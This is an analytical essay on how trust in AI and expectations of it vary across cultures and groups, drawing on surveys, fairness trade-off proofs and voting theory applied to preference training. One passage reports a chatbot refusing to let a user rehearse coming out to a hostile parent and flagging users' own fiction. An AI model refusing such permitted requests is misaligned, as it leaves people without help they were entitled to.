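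The survey cannot show what Africans in general think. About 90% of respondents had degrees, most had links to one of two workshops on trust and AI, and the form was in English. The question about what trust means did not mention AI. The survey also had no comparison group from elsewhere, and plenty of Europeans might also have described trust as a two-way relation.

*Beyond Abstract Compliance* applies these ideas by advising developers to work with a community over the long term, and to record whom they consulted and how the design reflects those people's values. An auditor could check this record, so a relational idea of trust can be specific enough to use.

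*Beyond the algorithm* discusses *xìn*, a Confucian virtue that includes keeping one's word. It argues that the urge to extend trust to machines comes largely from Western thought. That may be true, but Baier's followers are also Western, and they resist the urge as firmly as Confucians do.

### One company's idea of right and wrong

Chatbots raise the cultural question more sharply, because a few companies train models that people use all over the world. Developers use "alignment" to mean getting a model to behave in line with chosen values. In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2023) accuses leading companies of "moral absolutism", or treating their own ethics as correct for everybody. Few people would object to the companies' aim of helpful, harmless and honest answers, but Varshney asks whom the answers should help and whom they should not harm.

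Training can hide the disagreement. According to Varshney, firms that hired workers to judge a model's answers made the workers apply the AI company's values, and sometimes withheld their pay if they didn't. A reward model trained on those choices would learn little about what the workers thought was right. Varshney compares this with colonial rule, which replaced local moral traditions with Western ones. The comparison is strained in that colonial governments used force, while people can close a chatbot. It fits better where a hospital or school has built a service on a model whose values it can't change.

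Varshney finds an alternative in Hindu thought, which distinguishes two kinds of duty. *Sādhāraṇa-dharma* covers what everyone should do, such as telling the truth and not harming living things. *Viśeṣa-dharma* covers what is right for a particular person in a particular position. For example, a doctor who believes in honesty may still lie to spare a patient a shock. Applied to AI, this would mean a small core of common values, with each community adding its own.

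Communities could do this only if companies let them retrain the models at a price they could afford. Jacaranda Health, which works in East Africa, has done something similar with Meta's open model Llama 2. It trained the model further on 322 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Swahili and taught it to answer questions about health and farming.

One objection is that a community could teach a model to be cruel. The common core is meant to prevent that, but people would have to agree on what belongs in it, and supporters of a common standard already face that problem. Another objection is that anyone who can retrain a model can also remove its safeguards. Varshney calls this worry paternalistic and cites an argument that open models add negligible risk. That reply dates from the time of GPT-4 and Llama 3, and models have since become far more capable, so it needs new evidence. Varshney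 also works for IBM, which belongs to an alliance that promotes open models, as the paper more or less discloses.

### Who speaks for a community

Some Indigenous groups have demanded collective control over data about them. In 2010 scientists published genetic data from Archbishop Desmond Tutu and four San people of southern Africa. The participants had consented, ethics committees had approved the study and the Namibian government had issued a permit. San leaders were shocked that nobody had asked their councils.

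Benjamin attended a workshop in 2013 where San council members discussed the matter with other geneticists. The council members wanted training so that San people could contribute to the research and question it. They also wanted anyone who reused the data to ask permission again and share the benefits. The geneticists doubted this was possible because they could not control what others did with public data. AI developers who collect text and pictures from the internet create the same problem on a much larger scale.

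The councils claim that a group can have a right to refuse even when its members have individually agreed. Such a right makes sense for genetic data, since one person's DNA reveals something about relatives who were never asked. But it also gives power to whoever speaks for the group. A San leader's letter of complaint called the participants "simple rural San", too uneducated to judge the project, a description they might have objected to. Some council members also hoped that a genetic test could show who was really San, and the geneticists had to explain that it couldn't.

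Varshney acknowledges a similar problem with Hindu ethics. Critics say it should not guide anyone while Hindu society oppresses Dalits, the people below the traditional caste hierarchy. Varshney sides with those who think the philosophy can be separated from caste, but also notes that Hindu nationalists have used arguments against colonialism to justify attacks on Muslims. The values described as "local" may be those of the people who hold power in a place.

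A partial solution is to require consent from both the community and the individual. Amugongo and colleagues mention research rules in southern Africa under which the community must agree before researchers can ask individuals, so either can refuse. This protects people from being included against their will, but it doesn't help someone who wants what her community rejects. A young woman who wants a chatbot's advice on contraception may need protection from her elders more than from an American company. That protection requires rights that hold in every community, as supporters of a common standard have always said.

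### Whether trustworthiness becomes a matter of opinion

Knowles and colleagues suggest that trustworthiness is "at least partially subjective". If that meant a system is untrustworthy whenever someone distrusts it, no developer could be wrongly accused, and gathering evidence would have little point.

The view that some people are right to distrust AI doesn't require trustworthiness to be a matter of opinion. Peanuts are safe for most people and dangerous for someone with an allergy, and both are facts about food safety. Similarly, a system may deserve one person's trust and not another's because they face different losses, and outsiders can check what those losses are. People can also be wrong about the system itself, even if their fears are reasonable.

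Larger losses don't always justify distrust, though. A fraudster has more to lose than anyone from an accurate fraud-detection model, but nobody needs to make the model benefit him. The test must count only losses that people have a fair claim to avoid. Deciding which losses those are requires judging what people deserve, and Knowles and colleagues are deeply suspicious of such judgments.

Knowles and colleagues also say that experience of a callous institution is sufficient cause to distrust the AI it uses. That is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing else about the system. But if later evidence could not change that judgment, an institution with a bad history could not earn trust and would have less reason to improve. Knowles and colleagues expect some distrust to fade as developers respond to people's objections. Their best advice is to treat distrust as a sign that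 something may be wrong and to investigate it, which officials can do without assuming that it is always correct.

### Refusing when there is no way out

Hart could refuse to join a study and keep coming to the clinic, but people who depend on the state often have no such choice. In 2009 the UK Border Agency began testing the DNA, hair and nails of some asylum seekers, mainly East Africans, to check whether they came from Somalia. Geneticists protested that genes do not follow national borders. An official letter promised that "all samples will be provided voluntarily", but the agency's instructions allowed staff to count a refusal against an applicant's credibility, provided it was not the main reason for rejecting the applicant.

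Benjamin could quote objections from advocates and scientists but not from asylum seekers, who risked deportation if they refused. A right to refuse gives people very little protection when officials can treat refusal as evidence of guilt.

A claimant who asked DWP not to score her request might arouse the same suspicion. The department could reduce this risk by hiding refusals from its employees, as it already hides whether the model referred a request. But it would presumably want an employee to check every request from someone who had refused, because otherwise all fraudsters would refuse. Claimants who refused would then wait longer for their money. Waiting is hardest for the poorest, so the people the argument is meant to protect would be least able to use an individual right to refuse.

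Groups can sometimes refuse a system on behalf of the people it targets. Civil rights organisations and a trade union federation sued the Dutch government over SyRI, and in 2020 judges in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life. Residents of the targeted neighbourhoods did not have to opt out one by one or risk their benefits.

If Amsterdam's Participation Council had been able to veto Smart Check, it might have protected welfare applicants in a similar way by preventing the pilot. But a veto would have left applicants with the old process, which van der Vliet's group considered discriminatory too.

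## How far people's expectations of AI conflict

Two benefit claimants can disagree about whether to trust the Advances model even though they want the same thing from it. Both want quick, even-handed decisions, but only one has always had them from the department. A survey would record that they trust AI to different degrees, but this doesn't show that they hold the model to conflicting standards, because the same improvements would please them both.

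People's expectations of AI conflict when they trust it for different reasons or want it to serve different values. Someone who trusts a system because it passed its tests needs something different from its makers than someone who trusts only officials who care about her. One user may want a chatbot to refuse dangerous questions, while another wants it to answer everything. Polls mostly measure how much people trust AI, so a large gap between two countries may reflect different experiences rather than conflicting values.

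### How much people trust AI

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They ran the study independently, with some funding from KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on AI. They asked people how willing they were to rely on an AI system's output and to share information with it. On average, 46% were willing to trust AI, ranging from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria.

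The researchers found a consistent difference between advanced and emerging economies, as the International Monetary Fund classifies them:

| Share of people who | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Are willing to trust AI systems | 39% | 57% |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 52% | 69% |
| Use AI at least every few months | 58% | 80% |
| Have experienced or seen benefits from AI | 65% | 82% |
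| Think current rules and safeguards are adequate | 37% | 55% |
| Are concerned about the risks of AI | 79% | 78% |

The last row is the odd one out. People in the two groups differ over nearly everything except how much the risks concern them.

The polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries for its annual AI Monitor. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness about AI are now almost level worldwide, and that the same people often feel both. Similarly, in a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 68% of people felt optimistic and 61% felt worried, so at least 29% felt both. Much of the disagreement about AI is therefore between feelings held by the same person.

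The public relations firm Edelman polled five countries in late 2025 and found that 87% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Gillespie and colleagues had earlier put the figures at 68% and 41%. The gap is 55 points in one poll and 27 in the other, and differences in how the questions were worded probably account for a good part of that discrepancy.

Surveys give conflicting results on whether people are warming to AI. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 50% to 41%. But Stanford HAI reports that in Ipsos surveys, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. In France it rose by ten points between 2022 and 2025. The years only partly overlap, and the questions differed. Ipsos asked people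 whether they agreed with a favourable statement, while the Melbourne team let them answer that benefits and risks were balanced.

The samples have limits too. The Melbourne team surveyed about 1,000 people in each country, so Latvia counts for as much as China in the global averages. The survey was online, and half of the respondents had been to university. Stanford HAI points out that the Nigerians in the sample were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. Ipsos's samples are similarly skewed in several of the poorer countries it covers.

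### A prediction and a demand

Ipsos asked people whether they trust AI not to discriminate or show bias towards any group. 80% said they did in India and China, compared with 33% in Sweden. Ipsos also asked whether products and services that use AI should have to disclose it. Agreement varied less on this question, from 68% to 91% across all the countries.

People answering the question about discrimination were predicting how AI will behave. A Swede who doubts that AI is fair may object to discrimination just as strongly as an Indian who thinks it is fair. The question about disclosure was about what companies ought to do. Answers to it differed much less between countries, and only those answers directly show people's standards.

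People may also answer the first question by comparing AI with the officials and employers they know. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that in the previous year's survey, 54% trusted AI not to discriminate, but only 45% trusted other people not to. Someone who has often faced prejudice might trust AI to be fair simply because they expect worse from people.

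People probably agree about disclosure less than they appear to. They give up nothing by telling a pollster that companies should be open, and the question doesn't specify what companies should reveal. Disclosure could mean a label on an advertisement or a letter telling a claimant that a model had flagged her request. A claimant and a taxpayer who both support disclosure could still disagree about whether the Department for Work and Pensions should withhold details that might help fraudsters.

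### Why poorer countries trust AI more

People in poorer countries trust AI more than people in richer countries, but within countries the pattern is reversed. Ipsos found that richer people were less nervous about AI than poorer people. Gillespie and colleagues found that people with high incomes were about twice as likely to trust it as people with low incomes. If higher income makes people more trusting, the difference between countries is surprising.

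Part of the answer may be who fills in online surveys. Suppose that in a poorer country 20% of people are well off and 65% of them trust AI, while only 30% of everyone else does. The true national figure is then

$$0.2\times 65\%+0.8\times 30\%=37\%$$

If well-off people make up 80% of an online panel, the same calculation gives 58%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a skewed panel could by itself produce a gap about as large as the one in the Melbourne study. There is some reason to suspect such a skew, because the survey found more AI use in emerging economies, while Stanford HAI notes that adoption across whole populations rises with a country's income.

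Gillespie and colleagues found that the gap remained when they controlled for age and education. This counts against the sampling explanation but can't rule it out, because statistical controls can't replace the missing answers of people who are not online.

Another explanation, suggested by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, is that AI offers people in poorer countries relatively larger benefits and opportunities. A program that helps to diagnose disease is a convenience in a city full of doctors, but it could be the only expert advice in a district that has none. The more someone could gain relative to what she could lose, the weaker the evidence she needs before it is sensible to trust AI. If her possible gain is four times her possible loss, any chance of a good result above 20% is enough.

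This would also explain why richer people within a country trust AI more. In the Melbourne survey, 80% of people with high incomes had experienced benefits from AI, compared with 60% of those with low incomes, and 70% had some training in it, compared with 18%. So Nigerian and Finnish professionals may both trust AI because they expect it to be useful to them, although the Nigerians expect more.

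People in some countries may also be more likely to agree with any survey statement, which would inflate reported trust there. This can't fully explain the difference, because the same habit should also have raised the share who said they were concerned about risks, and that share was no higher in emerging economies. In India, where trust was among the highest, only 48% agreed that AI needs regulation, the lowest share in any country.

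These explanations could all be true even if people in rich and poor countries want the same things from AI. The survey gives some direct evidence that they have similar fears. In almost every country, the greatest concern was either cybersecurity or the loss of human contact. Job loss ranked first or tied for first in China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Either bias or environmental damage ranked last in every country.

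### Using AI without trusting it

In the Melbourne survey, 66% of people used AI at least every few months, but only 46% were willing to trust it. The correlation between trust and use was 0.48, so differences in trust account for about 23% (0.48 squared) of the variation in how often people use AI.

One reason is that people think better of AI's ability than of its safety. On average, 65% believed that AI systems give accurate output and a helpful service, but only 52% thought they were safe, secure and ethically sound. Even in Finland, half thought AI provided a helpful service. A Finn can reasonably use a chatbot to tidy up an email, where little is at stake if the result is poor, and still refuse to tell it anything personal.

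Other people use AI because they feel they have to. Of the employees who used it at work, almost half worried about being left behind if they didn't, 66% had at some point relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of it. Distrust doesn't seem to be the main reason other employees don't use AI. Of those who never used it at work, 58% said it wasn't useful or required for their job, and only 12% said they didn't trust it.

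A company therefore can't cite its number of users as proof that the public trusts its product, still less that the product meets the public's standards. These users also chose to use AI, at least to some degree. Usage doesn't show what people think of systems such as the Advances model, which scores them whether they like it or not.

### What trust rests on

Gillespie and colleagues also built a statistical model of what predicts trust in AI. By far the strongest predictor was institutional: whether people thought the existing safeguards were adequate and had confidence in the organisations developing and using AI. The number for each factor shows the strength of its link with trust:

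| Factor | Link with trust |
|---|---|
| Safeguards and confidence in institutions | 0.62 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 |
| Knowledge of AI and training in it | 0.11 |
| Concern about risks | −0.08 |

If these grounds are the same everywhere, much of the difference between Nigeria and Finland comes from differing opinions of the safeguards. In Nigeria, 70% of people thought them adequate, compared with 23% in Finland. Finns and Nigerians could agree that AI deserves trust when someone competent oversees it, and disagree only about whether anyone competent does. That would be easier to resolve than a clash of values, although people also disagree about which regulators they would trust to oversee AI.

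The model provides suggestive but limited evidence. People answered all the questions in the same sitting, so someone who likes AI may have given favourable answers about trust, benefits and safeguards alike. The researchers say their models don't establish causes, though they often write of one factor "influencing" another. They also pooled the answers from all 47 countries, so a strong link in the combined data doesn't prove that people in every country reason the same way.

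People also trust AI more for some uses than for others. The researchers randomly assigned each person questions about either AI in general or one use of it. For health care, 52% were willing to trust AI, compared with 42% for hiring and promotion. Health care was the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries. The researchers suggest this is because people see a direct benefit in better diagnosis and already trust doctors, which again points to people in different countries having similar reasons for trust.

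But a questionnaire can only detect the reasons for trust that its writers thought to include. This one measured trustworthiness with nine statements about qualities such as accuracy, security and fairness. Many people in the survey of African AI specialists trusted those who listened to them, which would have been hard to express by agreeing with a statement about accurate output. To find out whether people's standards differ, researchers have to let them choose their own words or at least ask them directly about values.

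### Earlier attempts to compare values

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) is the best-known attempt to compare the values people want machines to follow. Website visitors from 233 countries and territories imagined a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups should die. They made about 40 million choices in total. Most preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

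The researchers sorted countries into three broad groups with somewhat different preferences. For instance, the preference for saving the young was much weaker in a group that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. People shared this preference but differed mainly in how strongly they held it.

Critics thought the website's design created some of these preferences. It forced visitors to choose between, say, an old man and a young one, so its results could not distinguish people who valued the young more from people who thought a car should ignore age. When Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, added the option for the car to treat everyone equally, most people chose it. The website's visitors had also selected themselves, and many were young men.

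A deeper objection is that a popular preference might still be wrong. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving decided that cars must not use age or sex to choose whom to save. If the commission was protecting a right, a worldwide majority in favor of saving the young would not have given it a reason to change its mind.

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch and colleagues (2022) asked three groups of Americans how important they considered values such as safety, privacy and fairness: 743 people representative of the US population, 755 online workers and 175 people who worked on AI. The AI practitioners considered the values less important than the public did, and emphasised different ones. This supports the complaint that the people who build AI don't share the priorities of the people it affects.

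Women and Black respondents rated the values as more important than other respondents did, which fits the argument that people with more to lose set a higher standard. But liberals, rather than people who reported having experienced discrimination, were the most inclined to put fairness first. Political outlook may shape people's standards as much as personal experience does, at least in the United States.

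The survey predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't show what people want from chatbots today. It does cover values, though, which many later comparisons between experts and the public do not. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey that Stanford HAI reports, 84% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of American adults, though both groups presumably want patients to get better. The two groups gave similar answers about elections, where only 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected a positive effect.

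### What people ask for in their own words

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied answers that people wrote in their own words for PRISM, a public dataset about what people want from chatbots and how they talk to them. PRISM's organisers asked 1,500 people to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave, and to describe in two to five sentences the traits it should have and anything it should avoid.

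One researcher read all the answers and recorded which values each person requested or opposed, using a list adapted from earlier research on human values. Truthfulness was requested by 49% of people, far more than any other value. The next most common requests were a friendly and caring manner (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and keeping people safe (21%). Only 12% asked for equality or social justice.

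Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's figures alone don't establish their conclusion that different people want different things. They base it on the finding that truthfulness was the only value at least a quarter of people requested. But the average answer was 40 words, and people wrote down whatever came to mind first. Someone who asked for accuracy and forgot to mention politeness may still want a polite chatbot. The researchers themselves say that people may leave out things they want because they take them for granted.

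What people meant by truthfulness is better evidence of a conflict. Most just asked for answers that were "factual" or "accurate", but those who explained themselves had several different ideas:

- Some wanted the model to present all sides and let them decide.
- Some wanted it to rely on reputable sources or the consensus of experts.
- A smaller group looked to scientific methods, such as peer review.
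- Others wanted the truth even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect.

A chatbot can often meet all of these expectations at once. It can cite good sources, describe the main objections and admit what it doesn't know, which many people also requested. The expectations conflict when experts largely agree and a user thinks they are wrong. One person wanted "multiple worldviews" represented "with equal weight", but no answer about vaccines can do that and also follow the medical consensus. In one of the PRISM conversations, a user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe, received correct answers and considered them propaganda. More accurate answers would not have helped, because the user and the model's developers disagreed about whom to believe.

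Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't count how many people held each idea of truth, so their results don't show whether this conflict divides the public in half or involves a small minority. Other research they mention found the same kind of problem with accessibility. People in three countries agreed that AI in education should be accessible, but Nigerians took this to mean good output, while Germans and Japanese took it to mean personalised teaching.

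### How firm the figures are

A second person independently coded 10% of the answers, so that the researchers could check how far the results depended on who was reading. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agreed and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, then

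$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two coders agree on 80% of cases and chance alone would give 60%, their score is $0.2/0.4=0.5$. The two human coders scored 0.49, which is usually considered moderate. They disagreed most about what counted as a friendly manner or a request for customisation, so another coder could easily have produced different percentages for those categories. The figure for truthfulness is probably more reliable, because people so often used plain words for it.

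The researchers also had a language model code the answers. Its agreement with the first human coder on the same sample was 0.55, and nine of its ten most frequent values matched the coder's. The coder had seen the model's results before finishing the work, which makes this agreement weaker evidence that the coding is reliable.

The PRISM sample is also less global than the paper's phrase "75 countries" suggests. All the participants wrote in English and did paid tasks online. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale acknowledge that one country represented Africa and two represented South America. They compared regions and found that people from German-speaking Europe were 21 percentage points more likely to request careful reasoning, while Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to request truthfulness. But they tested many combinations without a prior hypothesis, so some of the differences may be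 due to chance.

Differences within countries were sometimes about as large as those between them. Men were 12 or 13 points less likely than others to ask for a friendly manner. People with a graduate degree were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. If a company made one chatbot for each country, its customers would therefore still disagree a lot about how it should behave.

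What people say they want may also differ from what they choose. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations. In 12 of them, the model's answers included factual claims, and nine of those 12 contained at least one error. Twice, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. The models date from around 2023, so the error rate is weak evidence about current ones. The users' choices are still a concern, because someone who wants the truth can reward a plausible mistake without noticing.

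### Where people openly disagree

The best evidence of conflict comes from values that some people requested and others rejected. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale measured this with a simple score. They took the number of people for a value or the number against it, whichever was smaller, and divided it by everyone who mentioned the value. The maximum is 0.5, when opinion is evenly split. Applied to their counts, the formula gives:

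| Feature | For | Mixed | Against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Taking sides or influencing users | 12 | 5 | 265 | 0.04 |
| Customisation | 183 | 3 | 17 | 0.08 |
| Guardrails | 106 | 18 | 38 | 0.23 |
| Seeking a relationship with the user | 43 | 2 | 15 | 0.25 |
| Behaving like a human | 131 | 22 | 76 | 0.33 |

Nearly everyone agreed that a chatbot should not try to influence them, but they disagreed about what would count as neutral. Some complained of a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others of a "woke/liberal" one, and a change that satisfied the first group might well draw complaints from the second.

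People were most evenly divided over whether chatbots should be human-like. Those in favour wanted warmth, humour or natural conversation, and some wanted emotional support. A few asked for empathy even though they knew it would be an illusion. Those against thought a chatbot should keep its distance, and some found the idea of a human-like one creepy or feared it would replace human relationships.

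Much of this dispute is about how each person's own chatbot should behave. One person wrote that it should never sound human "unless otherwise asked", and one user can enjoy a humanlike companion while another uses a plainer version. The dispute becomes a conflict about society when someone thinks nobody should have such a companion, perhaps because lonely people might come to depend on it.

Guardrails, the limits that developers put on what a model will say or do, are harder to treat as a personal preference. Supporters wanted to prevent harm, including to other people. Opponents complained of censorship and watered-down answers. A person who wants a chatbot to refuse to help terrorists needs that limit to apply to other users too.

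Even so, the two sides sometimes agree about which harms matter. One respondent was frustrated that a model refused to role-play coming out as transgender or gay to a hostile parent. The refusal was presumably meant to protect vulnerable people, but here it stopped one from preparing for a difficult conversation. Many supporters of guardrails might call that a mistake. Other respondents complained that a model had flagged their own fiction. Better judgment by the model could settle cases like these, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks adults should be able to read anything.

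### How much is shared

People agree more about what they expect of AI than the polls on trust suggest. In the Melbourne study, 70% thought AI needs regulation, the majority view in every country but India. At least 60% in every country supported international laws, and 87% overall wanted laws against misinformation made with AI. People also support disclosure and almost unanimously dislike being influenced. Governments and companies can therefore treat a fair number of demands as common, even in countries where trust is high.

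But most of these demands are general. People who want a law against misinformation may disagree about which claims are false, just as people who want truthful chatbots disagree about which authorities to believe. Agreement on the general demands would rule out a chatbot that knowingly lied or a company that completely hid its use of AI, but would help much less in deciding what a chatbot should tell someone who distrusts doctors.

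Outright opposition looks small by comparison. Only 76 of the 1,500 people in PRISM said they didn't want a chatbot to behave like a human, and only 38 opposed guardrails. These are minimum figures, because nobody asked the rest about either subject, and many more might have objected if asked. But the figures are no evidence that people's values are too far apart for them to agree on anything.

A conflict can be serious even if it involves few people. The person who needed to rehearse a conversation with a hostile parent had a strong claim to the model's help, even if few others wanted the same thing. Guardrails also have to protect people who have never used the model, since they are at risk if anyone can persuade it to give dangerous instructions. Supporters and opponents of these guardrails therefore can't both get the chatbot they want just by choosing different settings.

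## Whether one system can meet conflicting demands

A more accurate Advances model would please almost everyone. Honest claimants would face fewer checks, taxpayers would lose less to fraud and staff would waste less time. Better engineering can similarly provide a lot of what people want from AI. But some demands would still conflict, either because meeting one makes it mathematically impossible to meet another, or because a system has to give one answer to people who want different ones.

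### Equal accuracy, unequal risk

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups claim a benefit, and 500 of the claims in group A and 200 in group B are fraudulent. (Real fraud rates are usually far lower, but these numbers simplify the arithmetic.) In each group, a model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims, and 80% of the claims it flags are fraudulent. By these two measures, it treats the groups equally.

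In group A, the model flags 500 people, of whom 400 are fraudsters and 100 are honest. The group has 500 honest members, so each has a 20% chance of being flagged. In group B, the model flags 200 people, of whom 160 are fraudsters and 40 are honest. That group has 800 honest members, so each has a 5% chance of being flagged.

This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula that ties these quantities together:

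$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of honest people the model flags. The share of the group committing fraud is $p$, PPV is the share of flags that are correct, and FNR is the share of fraud the model misses. The formula gives an FPR of $1\times 0.25\times 0.8=20\%$ for group A and $0.25\times 0.25\times 0.8=5\%$ for group B. If fraud is more common in one group, and the model's flags are equally reliable and catch the same share of fraud in both, the model must flag a larger share of honest people in the group where fraud is more common.

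Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely an American defendant is to offend again. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the program's maker, answered that the label was correct about equally often for both races. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both findings. In those records 51% of black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants, so a program that was fair in Northpointe's sense could not also have had equal error rates.

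Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability rather than a flag. They wanted a score of 30% to mean a 30% chance of offending in each group, and they wanted the average score to be the same in both groups for future offenders and for non-offenders. A system can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or offending is equally common in both groups, and it can come close only if one of those is nearly true. The proof applies to any scores, however they are produced, so replacing the program with human officials, as Amsterdam did when it dropped Smart Check, doesn't avoid the conflict.

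### Who could complain

The benefits office in the example could equalise the risk to honest people in several ways, each with its own cost:

| Policy | Honest people checked (A / B) | Fraud caught (A / B) | Checks that find fraud (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% / 5% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% |
| Flag fewer people in A | 5% / 5% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 80% |
| Flag more people in B | 20% / 20% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 50% |
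| Check 20% of everyone at random | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 50% / 20% |

An honest person in group A can reasonably call the original model unfair, since she has done nothing to deserve four times the risk. If the office flags fewer people in group A, a taxpayer can reasonably object that 300 more fraudsters get away with it. Flagging more people in group B would put 120 more honest people through a check and help no one in group A. Random checks single nobody out, but they leave honest people in group A with the same risk as before and catch only a quarter as much fraud.

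These complaints are all reasonable, and how much each should count depends on what a flag leads to. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical idea, not a statistical one. False alarms matter a great deal when a flag helps keep someone in jail, but a group that gets more of them may not mind if a flag leads to an offer of help.

The true difference between two groups may also be smaller than the recorded one. A benefits office that has always checked group A more closely will have found more of that group's fraud. Kleinberg and colleagues measure reoffending by new arrests, which partly depend on where the police look. The formula would still hold, but a model that looked equally reliable for both groups in the recorded data might not be.

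The Advances model shows a pattern like the one in the example, with similar rejection rates for UK and non-UK nationals but proportionally more needless checks on non-UK nationals. That would happen if fraudulent requests were more common among non-UK nationals, or if the model caught a larger share of the fraud among them, and we can't tell which from the similar rejection rates.

Other items on the official lists of requirements can also conflict. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) compared every pair of five common aims, including fairness, privacy and robustness, and found examples of each harming the others. One standard way to protect privacy limits how much any single record can influence the model and adds random noise. This tends to reduce accuracy most for small or unusual groups, because the model needs those individual records to learn about them.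 Cresswell also cites a test of six defences against deliberately misleading inputs, in which all six made it easier for an attacker to work out whose data the model had trained on. These findings are about current techniques, and someone may invent better ones, but the fairness results are harder to overcome because they follow from arithmetic.

### One answer for 60% and 40%

Training a chatbot on people's preferences can lead it to give nearly everyone the majority's preferred answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer X and 40% prefer answer Y. A standard reward model will score X higher by only $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4. The developers then train the chatbot to seek high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised version of this training, which multiplies the odds of X over Y by $1.5^{\beta}$, where $\beta$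 measures how strongly the chatbot is trained to seek high scores. If the chatbot began by giving each answer half the time, it would give X 60% of the time with a $\beta$ of 1 and 98% of the time with a $\beta$ of 10.

That may be fine if X and Y are two ways to lay out a recipe. It is worse if the minority cares more. Suppose X is worth one point of satisfaction to each person who prefers it, and Y is worth three to each person who prefers it. If 60 of 100 people prefer X and 40 prefer Y, giving everyone X produces 60 points and giving everyone Y produces 120. The developers see only that 60 people clicked on X and 40 clicked on Y.

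Choices reveal a little about how much people care, because someone with a strong preference will choose more consistently than someone who is nearly indifferent. But Halpern and colleagues explain that two populations can produce exactly the same percentages even though X would give more total satisfaction in one and Y in the other. A population that doesn't care either way looks the same as one split evenly between people who strongly prefer X and people who strongly prefer Y. Under some assumptions, asking each person to make two comparisons instead of one would reveal the difference, and the time people take to decide may also help.

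People can also be in the minority on several things at once. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a user with unusual tastes in formality, detail and style, whose model gets all three wrong. If people split 60 to 40 on each of these, and the splits are unrelated, a model that follows the majority each time will fully suit only 22% of them.

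With three or more answers the majority may not win either. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), five people rank three colours:

- Two people prefer red to green and green to blue.
- Three people prefer blue to red and red to green.

A standard reward model, given enough data and freedom to score each answer separately, ranks options by how often they win a comparison. This is the Borda count, a voting method from the 18th century. If three of five people prefer blue to red and red to green, and the other two prefer red to green and green to blue, then red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two. The model therefore favours red, although three of the five people like blue best.

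*Jackpot!* treats this as a fault, but nobody ranks red last, which is a point in its favour. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, though critics say it also favours bland ones. Green's effect is odder. Nobody likes green best, yet removing it changes the result, because blue then beats red by three votes to two. For a chatbot, the options are sample answers that the developers generate, and adding several near-copies of one answer can also change the scores. The choice of which answers to show people may therefore influence the outcome more than their preferences do.

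### What Arrow's theorem adds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example with three people. One ranks three options ABC, another BCA and the third CAB. A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, so majority voting produces no ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every voting method has some fault of this kind.

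Arrow asked whether any method could turn people's rankings into a group ranking while meeting these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a proper ranking, never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group ranking.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

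No method can meet all the conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting can produce a cycle in which every option loses to another. The Borda count breaks the fourth condition, as green's effect on the ranking of red and blue shows.

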